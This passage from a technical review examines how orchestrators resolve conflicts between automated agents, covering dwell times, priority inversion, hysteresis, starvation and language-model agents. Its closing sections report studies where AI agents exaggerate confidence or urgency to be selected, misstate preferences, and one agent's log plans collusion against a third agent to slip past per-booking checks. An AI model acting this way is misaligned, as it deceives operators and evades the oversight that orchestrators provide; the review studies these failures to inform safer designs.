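The AURA experiment could not have revealed the problem of one agent locking a variable that another needed to change, because only the service agent changed the quotas and only the energy agent changed the cap. The dwell time caused six rejections on q₁ and five on the cap, each because the same agent had changed that variable earlier. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest joint proposals as an improvement, but these would introduce the problem. Their dwell-time rule checks every variable that a proposal touches, so whenever the energy agent had just lowered the cap, the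 service agent would have to wait up to eight seconds to raise the quota and the cap together.

### Priority inversion

Operating system engineers call this kind of fault *priority inversion*. A low-priority task delays a high-priority one by holding something the high-priority task needs. The best-known case occurred on Mars, where NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft landed in July 1997 and its computer began to restart unexpectedly within days.

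The computer had one processor, which always ran the most important task that was ready. A low-priority task that collected weather data shared a lock with a high-priority task that distributed data around the spacecraft. Only one of them could hold the lock at a time. The weather task usually released it quickly, but sometimes a medium-priority task took over the processor before it could. The high-priority task then had to wait for both. Another part of the software detected that the data had not gone out on time, treated this as a serious fault and restarted the computer.

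Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth and sent a correction to Mars that switched on *priority inheritance*, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily gets the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then finish before any medium-priority task ran.

Lending priority would not help with a dwell time. The energy agent in the server pool has already made its change, and the eight seconds must pass whatever its priority. Lending priority works only when a lock ends once a task is finished, because the orchestrator can then give the agent more bandwidth or computing time to finish sooner. For example, a function in the SOCRATES design could lock a setting while it measured the result of a change, and an agent could hold a lock while it moves work off a server before switching it off.

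### Letting urgent proposals through

The other remedy is to exempt urgent proposals from the dwell time. This brings back the overshoot from old readings that the dwell time prevents. The earlier pool, with a target of 70 servers and readings seven seconds old, shows how much harm this does:

| Servers after | 0 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dwell time | 64 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
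| Dwell time of 8 s for both agents | 64 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Latency agent exempt | 64 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The exempt latency agent brings the pool to 70 servers as fast as it would without any dwell time. It then adds two servers too many, and the energy agent removes them. The old readings lead the energy agent to propose a second removal, but the dwell time blocks it and the pool stays at 70. The exemption therefore leaves two surplus servers running for ten seconds. An agent that added 20 servers at a time could overshoot by 20.

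If both agents were exempt, the pool would swing as it does in the first row. Exemptions therefore have to be scarce, and agents should not be able to exempt themselves. According to Adamczyk, a June 2025 technical report by the O-RAN Alliance, which writes the O-RAN specifications, described a similar mechanism for the policies that rApps issue. Besides a priority, a policy can have a *preemption* flag, which allows it to displace another policy, and a *preempt protection* flag, which prevents others from displacing it. The report does not specify which policies should get the flags. If every supplier sets both flags on its own policies, no policy can displace another.

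### Orders that depend on the situation

Some urgent cases are predictable enough for the operator to write them into the priority order. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) divides a system's possible states into groups and gives each group its own order of goals. Its example is the semi-autonomous car described earlier, but here the planner has information about whether the driver is tired. For an attentive driver, a short journey ranks first, with a tolerance of ten seconds. For a tired driver, avoiding manual driving ranks first. On a map of Boston, the planner chose the direct route for an attentive driver and, for a tired driver, a longer route on roads where the car could drive itself.

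Fixed weights cannot always imitate such an order. Wray and colleagues construct a four-state case in which the right choices require the first goal to have a weight of exactly one third in two states and two thirds in the other two. Calculating the ranked plan took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as calculating a weighted one on the same processor.

The planner works on one part at a time and treats the values of the other parts as fixed. Wray and colleagues prove that this converges if the part with the largest remaining error always settles first and then stays fixed. The car seems to meet this condition because a driver in the model can become tired but does not recover, so the planner can settle the tired states first, without reference to the attentive ones. A system that can pass from one part to another and back has no such natural order.

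They also show that the resulting plan is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each part of the state space is a player. No part can get a better result, judged by its own priority order, by changing only its own choices. An orchestrator whose order depends on the situation is therefore much like several agents with different goals, and can undo its own work.

### Switching back and forth

Suppose an orchestrator ranks energy first while the response time is below 100 ms and latency first otherwise. Under the energy-first order, the response time is 105 ms, so the orchestrator switches to latency first and starts more servers. This lowers the response time to 90 ms, so the orchestrator switches back, and the response time rises to 105 ms again. The orchestrator will keep switching between the two orders even though the load has not changed and no agents are in conflict.

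Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for entering and leaving a priority order, prevents the orchestrator from switching back and forth. For example, the orchestrator could switch to latency first at 100 ms and return to energy first only below 80 ms. If the switch lowers the response time by 15 ms, to 90 ms, the orchestrator stays with latency first. With a lower threshold of 95 ms, it would switch back and the cycle would continue. Under a steady load, a gap between the thresholds that is larger than the effect of the switch is enough. If readings are noisy, the gap also has to allow for the noise.

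The drawback is that the priority order now depends on past response times as well as the current one. At 90 ms the orchestrator may be following either order, and after a busy hour it can keep extra servers running long after the load has fallen enough to put energy first. The thresholds also fail if the response time keeps drifting under both orders, for example because a queue grows steadily under one and shrinks under the other. The system then still swings between the thresholds, but more slowly. Basing the switch on something the orchestrator does not influence, such as the number of incoming requests, avoids this feedback loop.

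A priority order that depends on location can also trap an agent in a loop. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) studies robots whose order of goals depends on their context, such as a coral reef or a corridor with workers. A planner can work out the best route for each context separately and join the results, but the joined plan may contain a loop. Suppose a taxi ranks speed first in town and comfort first on rough ground. The town plan takes a short cut across the rough ground, where the other plan sends the taxi back to the smooth streets, and the town plan then sends it out again.

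To find such loops, the planner gives the destination a value of 1 and every other state a value of 0. It then repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead towards the destination under the joined plan. Any state that still has a value of 0 at the end cannot reach the destination. The planner repairs the loops using a ranking of the contexts. It keeps the actions for the higher-ranked contexts and replans the lower-ranked ones around them. If a loop remains, it also replans the next context up.

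In simulations, the robots reached their destinations this often:

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2015 method, applied to one context after another | 39% | 28% | 89% |
| Separate plans, joined | 88% | 83% | 95% |
| Separate plans, joined and repaired | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with contexts inferred from examples | 97% | 96% | 63% |

In the last row, the planner inferred from ten expert journeys which context applied where, and it was sometimes wrong. The check found no loops in these plans either, because it passes a state if there is any chance of reaching the destination from it.

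The repair assumes that a loop-free plan respecting the ranking of contexts exists, and it needs a complete model of the robot's world. The calculation grows with the square of the number of states, so it is too large for a network with billions of possible settings. Operators of a smaller system could use it to test a new set of orders before switching them on.

An operator may also discover that the priority order itself is wrong. Adamczyk proposes a *supervisor*, a component that monitors performance after the orchestrator's decisions and can reset the ranking, change the cooldown length or switch to another rule. It could correct a mistake like the one in his simulations, where enforcing the wrong winner did more harm than leaving the conflicts alone. But that comparison uses averages over hours of simulated operation, so a supervisor that reacted within a minute would often be responding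 to random variation. It could switch back and forth between two rankings as often as the agents had changed their settings. Adamczyk tested the rules and the learned resolver but not the supervisor.

### Goals that wait forever

A strict order sets no limit on how long a low-ranked goal can go unserved. The operator wants this in a short overload, but in a long one the lowest-ranked goals get nothing, which is called *starvation*. Similarly, lower-ranked users in the xTRUCE overload test bore almost the entire shortfall. A ranking also cannot represent that some goals become more important the longer they wait. For example, a backup can safely be skipped for an hour, but perhaps not for a month.

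Operating systems counter starvation with *ageing*, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits. Suppose web traffic could use all 100 servers in a pool around the clock, and a backup needs 20 of them for an hour. The backup starts at level 5 and rises one level for each hour it waits. After four hours it reaches level 1 and runs, then starts again at level 5. The backups get done, but the web service is 20 servers short for one hour in five, and that hour may fall in the evening peak.

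Reserving four servers permanently for backups would provide the same 20 server-hours every five hours. The web service would always have 96 servers instead of alternating between 100 and 80, which is usually better because delays grow steeply as a system nears its capacity. Ageing suits work that cannot be spread out this way. In either case, the operator should make sure that no amount of waiting raises a routine task above a safety goal.

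Ageing also weakens the proofs of convergence, which rely on every change being an improvement under one fixed priority order. Ageing continually changes that order. The pool in the example never reaches a stable state, even under constant load.

### New agents and agents that learn

The orchestrator needs a rank for each new agent and a list of the settings that agent affects. Adamczyk warns that updating this information by hand is slow and error-prone in a large network. Adding one agent to 20 others creates 20 new pairs that might conflict, and a software update to an existing agent can change whether it conflicts with each of the others. AURA avoids part of this work because it checks declared changes and keeps no list of applications, but somebody still has to decide where a new agent's proposals rank.

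Agents that learn can change their behaviour even when nobody installs anything new. None of the network experiments described so far shows how such agents respond to an orchestrator. AURA's agents followed fixed rules, as did those in xTRUCE's main experiments. The xApps in COMIX and in the scheduler test by Cinemre and colleagues had learned their behaviour before the researchers combined them. Adamczyk's resolver learned too, but it was part of the orchestrator. The agents in Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit world did learn, but the results cover the rabbit's overall performance, not whether the agents adapted to the arbiter.

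Agents would probably adapt. Suppose two agents of equal rank each need 6 Mbps from a link that carries 10, and the orchestrator minimises the sum of their squared shortfalls, as xTRUCE does within a class. Each gets 5 Mbps. If one agent raises its target to 10, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. An agent that learns from its results would discover that exaggerating its target gets it more capacity. Exaggerating would not help it against a higher class, but an agent in the top class could take capacity from every agent in the classes below. The operator can limit this by capping the targets each agent may set.

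An agent that benefits from the current setting could also learn to exploit the dwell time by making a tiny change whenever the lock expires, which keeps every other agent out for another eight seconds. AURA's deadband excludes only changes smaller than one block, so a one-block change would still get through.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang plan to test AURA with learned agents, and expect its guarantees to hold however an agent decides. They are right about the capacity limit, because AURA checks every proposal against it. But the convergence guarantee may not hold, because it requires each change to be an improvement. Learning agents often try actions whose effects they don't yet know, and some of these make things worse. Belter and Głąbowski describe another problem, known from research on multi-agent learning. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because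 it includes the others.

### Recording why an action was accepted

An orchestrator usually checks a proposal once. Belter and Głąbowski propose that it should also record what made the proposal acceptable, and reconsider the decision when those reasons no longer hold. They call this *dependency-aware runtime assurance*. A decision *d* then consists of an action *a*, the assumptions α under which the action is safe, and its dependencies δ, such as the resources and other agents involved. It is valid at time *t* if

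State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ.

In words, the current state satisfies the assumptions, and the dependencies have not changed beyond acceptable limits.

Their example is a mobile network with little traffic. An energy agent proposes to switch off a *carrier*, one of the frequency bands on which a cell transmits. The proposal is valid only if traffic stays below a threshold, the remaining capacity is sufficient, and no other agent needs the carrier. These conditions hold when the orchestrator checks them. Then another agent predicts a rise in traffic and asks for more capacity, which makes the proposal invalid even though the energy agent made no mistake.

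The orchestrator can now accept the action, modify it, delay it, reject it, or roll it back if it has already happened. In the example, capacity ranks above energy, so the orchestrator modifies the action by reducing the carrier's power instead of switching it off. If that were impossible, it would delay or reject the action. If the carrier were already off, the orchestrator would switch it back on.

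Priority depends on how critical the service is, the operator's policies, and how soon an action would lose its value. The orchestrator also considers how much harm the conflict could do and whether it can undo the action. If time runs out, it rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed.

This improves on the expiry times in Adamczyk's framework, which end a command after a set period whether or not the reason for it still exists. It would also prevent the fan from staying off after the technician had gone home, if the system recorded the repair as the reason and could detect when the repair was finished.

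Many agents, particularly neural networks, cannot state their assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski would therefore collect the assumptions from the operator's rules, a snapshot of conditions at the time of the decision, methods that estimate which inputs influenced the agent, and records of how similar decisions turned out. When little is known, the orchestrator would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Network traffic changes constantly, so almost every decision would lapse immediately unless the limits on allowed change were generous.

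Checking also takes time. The decision, the check and the execution must all fit into one control cycle, which for an xApp may be as short as 10 milliseconds. Belter and Głąbowski suggest only simple comparisons before an action, with deeper analysis afterwards. They have not built or tested the system, so how much checking would fit is unknown.

Revisiting decisions can also cause oscillation. If traffic hovers around the threshold, the assumption repeatedly fails and recovers, and the carrier switches on and off with it unless the operator sets separate thresholds for switching on and switching off. A rollback changes a variable like any other action, so it must either wait for the dwell time or be exempt from it. It can also invalidate later decisions. If another agent has meanwhile given the carrier's share of the power supply to a neighbouring cell, switching the carrier back on breaks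 that agent's assumptions, and the orchestrator has to reconsider that agent's decision too. Some actions can't simply be reversed. For example, if an orchestrator has moved a running service to another site, returning it requires a second move, with its own overhead and assumptions.

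## Does priority arbitration work when the agents are language models?

A priority order only requires comparable proposals, so in principle it works the same way whether a proposal comes from a fixed rule or a language model. But language models may invent facts or submit proposals in the wrong format. They can also take many seconds to answer, and may answer the same question differently the next time. A language model can also argue for its own proposal, which matters if the orchestrator takes the argument into account.

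Xia and colleagues designed xTRUCE on the assumption that any proposal may be wrong. A gateway checks who sent a proposal, whether the sender is allowed to make it, whether the format is right and whether it has expired. A proposal that passes can still be nonsense, so the hard limits apply to every proposal. The orchestrator never waits for a model to answer. In the simulations it decided once a second, and each proposal stayed valid for two decisions unless the agent renewed it. A model that took five seconds per answer would have no valid proposal for three of every five seconds.

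### Telling an agent why it missed its target

Xia and colleagues tried xTRUCE with two live models, each of which started with a target that the network could not meet. ChatGPT-5.6 Terra was the service-quality agent, with a target of 20 Mbps. Claude Sonnet 5 was the energy agent, with a target cap of 50 watts, but an active cell in the simulation uses that much before it transmits anything.

After each round, the agents received one of three kinds of feedback. The most detailed kind, a *conflict certificate*, states how far each of the agent's targets fell short and which limits stood in the way. It gives each limit a *price*, an estimate of how much the result would improve if the operator loosened that limit slightly. The second kind states only whether the network met the target, and the third is no feedback at all. The agents saw the same network measurements in every case. The trials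 lasted 16 rounds, with 20 runs of each. The agents missed their targets in this share of rounds:

| Feedback | ChatGPT, data rate | Claude, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Met or not met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

With certificates, the median ChatGPT run met its target after one round of feedback, and the median Claude run did so within three. Claude had a setback in the second round because it set its cap to exactly the energy used in the first, and energy use then rose slightly.

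The trials are good evidence that an orchestrator should report the size of a shortfall, since the same models made little progress without it. But the agents met their targets by asking for less, so the miss rate doesn't show whether they settled for less than the network could have supplied. It also doesn't show that the task needs a language model. A one-line program could subtract a 9 Mbps shortfall from a 20 Mbps request and ask for 11 Mbps.

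The results for the three kinds of feedback are not evidence about the priority order, because xTRUCE used the same arbitration with all of them. In the experiment that varied the ranking, the agents followed fixed rules. How a language model behaves when it keeps losing to a higher-ranked agent is still unknown.

### A language model as judge

In xTRUCE, language models make proposals but never decide between them. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, let a language model do both in a simulated smart home. Seven language-model agents look after safety, health, security, privacy, energy, climate and maintenance. Every 20 seconds they all read the same measurements and issue commands. If agents send conflicting commands to one device, the system goes through up to four steps:

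1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model picks the winner, based on the commands, the measurements, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
3. If the model fails to decide, the agent with the highest score wins.
4. If scoring fails too, the agent with the highest fixed priority wins.

The score combines an agent's record with its priority:

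score = 0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

This scoring can reverse the fixed order. The energy agent has a priority of 0.6 and the climate agent 0.5. Suppose the system has accepted all their past commands, but half of the energy agent's commands caused conflicts and none of the climate agent's did. The energy agent then scores 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69, and the climate agent scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Apart from keeping the safety agent at the top, the fixed order settles conflicts only when two other methods have failed.

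In ten sessions with one of Google's Gemini models, all 3,916 decisions passed the system's checks, though passing doesn't mean a decision was good. Rangila and colleagues report that arbitration resolved every conflict and always preserved the safety agent's decisions. They don't report how many conflicts arose or which step settled them, so readers can't tell whether the model's judgements were better than the fixed priorities would have been.

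The safety agent is a language model, and no other agent can overrule it. If it mistook steam for smoke and unlocked the front door, the security agent could not stop it. In a real emergency, the home depends less on the model, because the devices use simple rules to respond to smoke, gas and flooding before any agent does.

### Do language models follow a stated order?

A model that settles conflicts by priority has to apply the order consistently. The closest evidence comes from tests of *instruction hierarchies*, which rank the sources of a model's instructions, usually with the developer above the user. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested popular models on 3,538 examples, and every model did much worse when instructions of different rank conflicted.

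*Control Illusion* (2025) reports that some models favoured one instruction whatever its rank. When two instructions required different languages, a Qwen model always followed the user's. Models followed the priority order better for simple choices, such as whether to write in capitals, than for quantities, such as text length. This is a bad sign for an orchestrator, which mostly deals with quantities. Two GPT-4o models, whose training covered instruction hierarchies, did best. When they pointed out a conflict, they almost never followed the lower-ranked instruction.

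These tests are almost two years old, and current models are much more capable. The tests also measured whether a model obeys ranked instructions, not whether it can judge between other agents' proposals. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) adds that the tool-use tasks in IHEval supplied ready-made actions, so the models did not choose their own actions in a changing environment.

An operator can test a judge by giving it the same conflict many times with the ranks swapped. If rank alone is meant to decide, the winner should change whenever the ranks do. But in that case the operator doesn't need a language model, because ordinary code can compare two priorities without error.

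### Fixed rules for robot arms

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, leave the decision to ordinary code. Their agents are simulated robot arms in a shared workspace, each with its own small language model. The model scores every action the arm is allowed to take and picks the best, so it cannot invent an impossible one. The arm then sends the orchestrator its chosen action and a short declaration of:

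- the objects and places it needs for itself
- the arms that have to act at the same time
- the conditions it needs or provides, such as an open cabinet door

The orchestrator removes actions in repeated passes until the remaining ones are compatible. If two arms need the same place, it keeps the action with the higher priority. An action that takes an object to its final destination ranks first, followed by actions that leave fewer remaining steps. If two actions still tie, it keeps the one from the lower-numbered arm. The orchestrator also removes joint actions that lack a partner and actions whose required conditions no agent provides. Every pass except the last removes at least one action, so the process always ends. The orchestrator tells a losing arm only to stop or wait, and the arm chooses its own next action.

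| Method | Success rate | Data sent per attempt (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 64.0% | 43 |
| Arms negotiate in a group chat (AutoGen) | 70.0% | 3,911 |
| Arms negotiate in rounds of dialogue (RoCo) | 58.0% | 3,147 |
| One language model plans for all arms | 66.7% | 113 |
| Simple scheduler without a language model | 73.3% | 84 |

The fixed rules needed far less communication than negotiation and succeeded about as often. With eight arms, a decision took less than 20 milliseconds under the fixed rules and 8 to 13 seconds under the two kinds of negotiation. When the arms had models of very unequal ability, the group chat's success rate fell to 57 percent, while the fixed rules' rate stayed at 67 percent.

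The rules did more to prevent collisions than to help agents complete tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed them, attempts that failed because of collisions rose by about 30 percent, but the success rate barely changed. The best method used no language model, so this task may not need one. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger ones might negotiate better.

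Fixed rules depend on what the agents declare. Yang and colleagues warn that weak models may omit or misstate their needs, and the orchestrator has no other way to learn of them. A language model acting as judge might notice a declaration that makes no sense, but it would be slower and less predictable than a fixed rule. Neither study compared the two on the same conflicts.

### Acting on old information

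While a language model works out its answer, other agents can change the system. Suppose the latency agent sees 64 servers and takes 20 seconds to decide to add six. In the meantime, another agent adds six for the same reason. The first agent's proposal then raises the pool to 76 instead of 70. A dwell time of eight seconds does not prevent this if the other agent acted more than eight seconds before the proposal arrived. Giving the latency agent top priority doesn't help either, because its proposal is still out of date.

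Database engineers call this a *stale read*. In a related fault, the *lost update*, one agent overwrites another's change without noticing. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures in teams of language-model agents are faults of this kind, and that long response times make them more likely.

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes both faults in a team of coding agents. The team has to remove an outdated option from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent deletes the option, and then three others update the code that used it. Two of them edit the same test file, and one version overwrites the other. The tests still pass, but they no longer check everything they should. One agent also relies on a value that the first agent deleted, which goes unnoticed until the final tests fail. The agents run in the planned order, but the plan does not record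 which data each one needs.

Mraz and colleagues ran four coding tasks five times each with two Claude models. On the Django task, letting some agents work in parallel cut the time by about 40 percent compared with running them one after another, but caused errors. When given the failed plan, the planning model identified the missing dependencies, and the corrected plan succeeded while still being 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one after another. The experiment shows that knowing the dependencies helps, but not that an orchestrator can find them before a run fails. On the easiest task, later agents repaired earlier mistakes even without coordination, and the team finished up to 2.4 times as fast.

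### Tracking what agents read and write

Mraz and colleagues propose that an orchestrator record each task's *footprint*, meaning everything the task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. In the server pool, the latency agent's footprint would include the server count it read, 64. When the agent's proposal arrived, the orchestrator would detect that the count had changed and prompt the agent to reconsider. This check works however long the model takes, whereas a dwell time has to be longer than the slowest answer.

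Footprints can also reveal conflicts between agents that change different things. Suppose one coding agent deletes a function because no code uses it, while another adds code that uses it. They edit different files, so comparing their changes finds no overlap. But their footprints show that each agent read something the other changed.

Mraz and colleagues have not built such an orchestrator. One difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what a language model will read, and it often reads more than it needs. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore lets the model dismiss harmless overlaps, such as a new line in a log file it has scanned. This avoids unnecessary rework, but the model could dismiss a real conflict. The operator would also have to decide how large a change makes a proposal invalid, as with the recorded assumptions that Belter and Głąbowski propose.

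*CoAgent* aims for *serializability*, meaning the result must match one the agents could have produced by acting one at a time in some order. A priority order could determine which agent goes first. Mraz and colleagues doubt that a guarantee as strict as serializability suits agents whose long-running tasks start further tasks.

Sometimes the orchestrator has no current information. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), 16 agents had four rounds to complete one job each. Service B could handle two jobs per round. Service A was down for two rounds and could then handle six per round, but the agents saw a report that was two rounds old and still showed A as down. If they all trusted the report, they could complete at most eight jobs, although the two services had room for 20. Adding 69 words about how A might recover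 sharply increased the number of completed jobs. An orchestrator could similarly tell its agents how old a report is and what may have changed since.

### Who decides what is urgent?

An agent that can influence its own priority has a reason to exaggerate. The three systems give agents different opportunities to do so:

| System | Who sets the order | What an agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| xTRUCE | The operator | The size of its targets and whether they are "hard" or "soft" |
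| S5-SHB | The designers, with some adjustment by residents | Its record of accepted commands and conflicts |
| Robot arms | A formula that compares actions | Its choice of action and the needs it declares |

xTRUCE settles hard targets before soft ones, and the agents choose these labels themselves. Suppose the operator considers the data rates of ordinary users more important than a limit on a cell's load. If the service agent labels the data rates as soft and the load agent labels its limit as hard, the load limit wins. The operator can close this loophole by fixing the labels as well as the ranks.

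Residents of the smart home can adjust four agents' priorities with two sliders, one between comfort and energy saving and the other between security and privacy. The second slider moves the security agent's priority between 0.6 and 1.0, so security can rank above health, which stays at 0.9. Security can also equal safety, but the safety agent still wins because the first step depends on which agent sent the command. Every command has a digital signature, which makes it hard for another agent to pose as the safety agent.

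A robot arm could avoid arbitration by not declaring a place it needs. The arms share one task, so they would gain nothing from the resulting collision. But agents from competing suppliers might gain from hiding their effects, and AURA would not detect this either. A safer design would calculate urgency from the orchestrator's own measurements. For example, it could treat a latency proposal as urgent only if the measured response time is above the limit.

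### Do language models misreport?

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a coordinator that selects agents by their stated confidence. Six agents each offered a search result and stated their confidence, from 0 to 1, that it was relevant. The coordinator selected the two that stated the highest confidence. When the instructions rewarded selection, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff.

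Penalising inaccurate statements reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff. The penalty grew with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by *d* paid off whenever

benefit of selection > η × d²,

where η is the weight of the penalty. If the benefit is 0.04 and η is 1, any exaggeration below 0.2 that wins selection is worthwhile. A larger η narrows the range, but an agent just below the cutoff can still gain. The same applies to an agent that can exaggerate its urgency under a priority order, because a tiny exaggeration may be enough to win the whole conflict.

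Zhou and colleagues then tried payment rules that also cancel the benefit of being selected. The agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible statement. Under two such rules, 2.1 and 0.8 percent crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3 percent under the accuracy penalty alone. But the coordinator needs an accurate estimate of how much an agent gains from selection, and has to check some of the results afterwards. In a simulation with a 5 percent error in the estimated gain, the better rule produced the right selection less than half the time. The rules also assume that payments influence the agents' choices, which may not be true of an agent built to save energy.

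The agents can exaggerate even when they know how likely they are to be right. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language-model agent its true chance of being right on each task, and it still misstated its confidence, mostly in one direction.

Agents have one less reason to lie when their priority doesn't depend on what they say about themselves. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets in which language-model agents rank the places they would like, such as jobs or schools. Under *random serial dictatorship*, one of the rules they tested, agents take turns in a random order and each gets its favourite among the places left. Lying cannot move an agent forward in the order, and may leave it with a place it likes less. Under the *Boston* rule, by contrast, an agent that fails to get a popular first choice may find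 its second choice already full, so it can gain by listing a safer place first.

Under two other rules, the agents reported their preferences truthfully far more often than people had in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under a rule that never rewards lying than under one that sometimes does, so an operator cannot predict their behavior from theory alone. Agents in a shared system can also hide their effects on one another, which was not possible in these markets.

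Agents can also get around a priority order by working together. In an experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents competed for time on graphics processors and could pay for guaranteed priority. One agent's log contains a plan to ally with a second agent against the third. The two allies would each book four of the eight cheap hours left, so the third would get none. An orchestrator that checks each booking separately would not detect such a plan, because the rules allow each booking. The published extracts illustrate what agents may attempt but don't show how often they do it.
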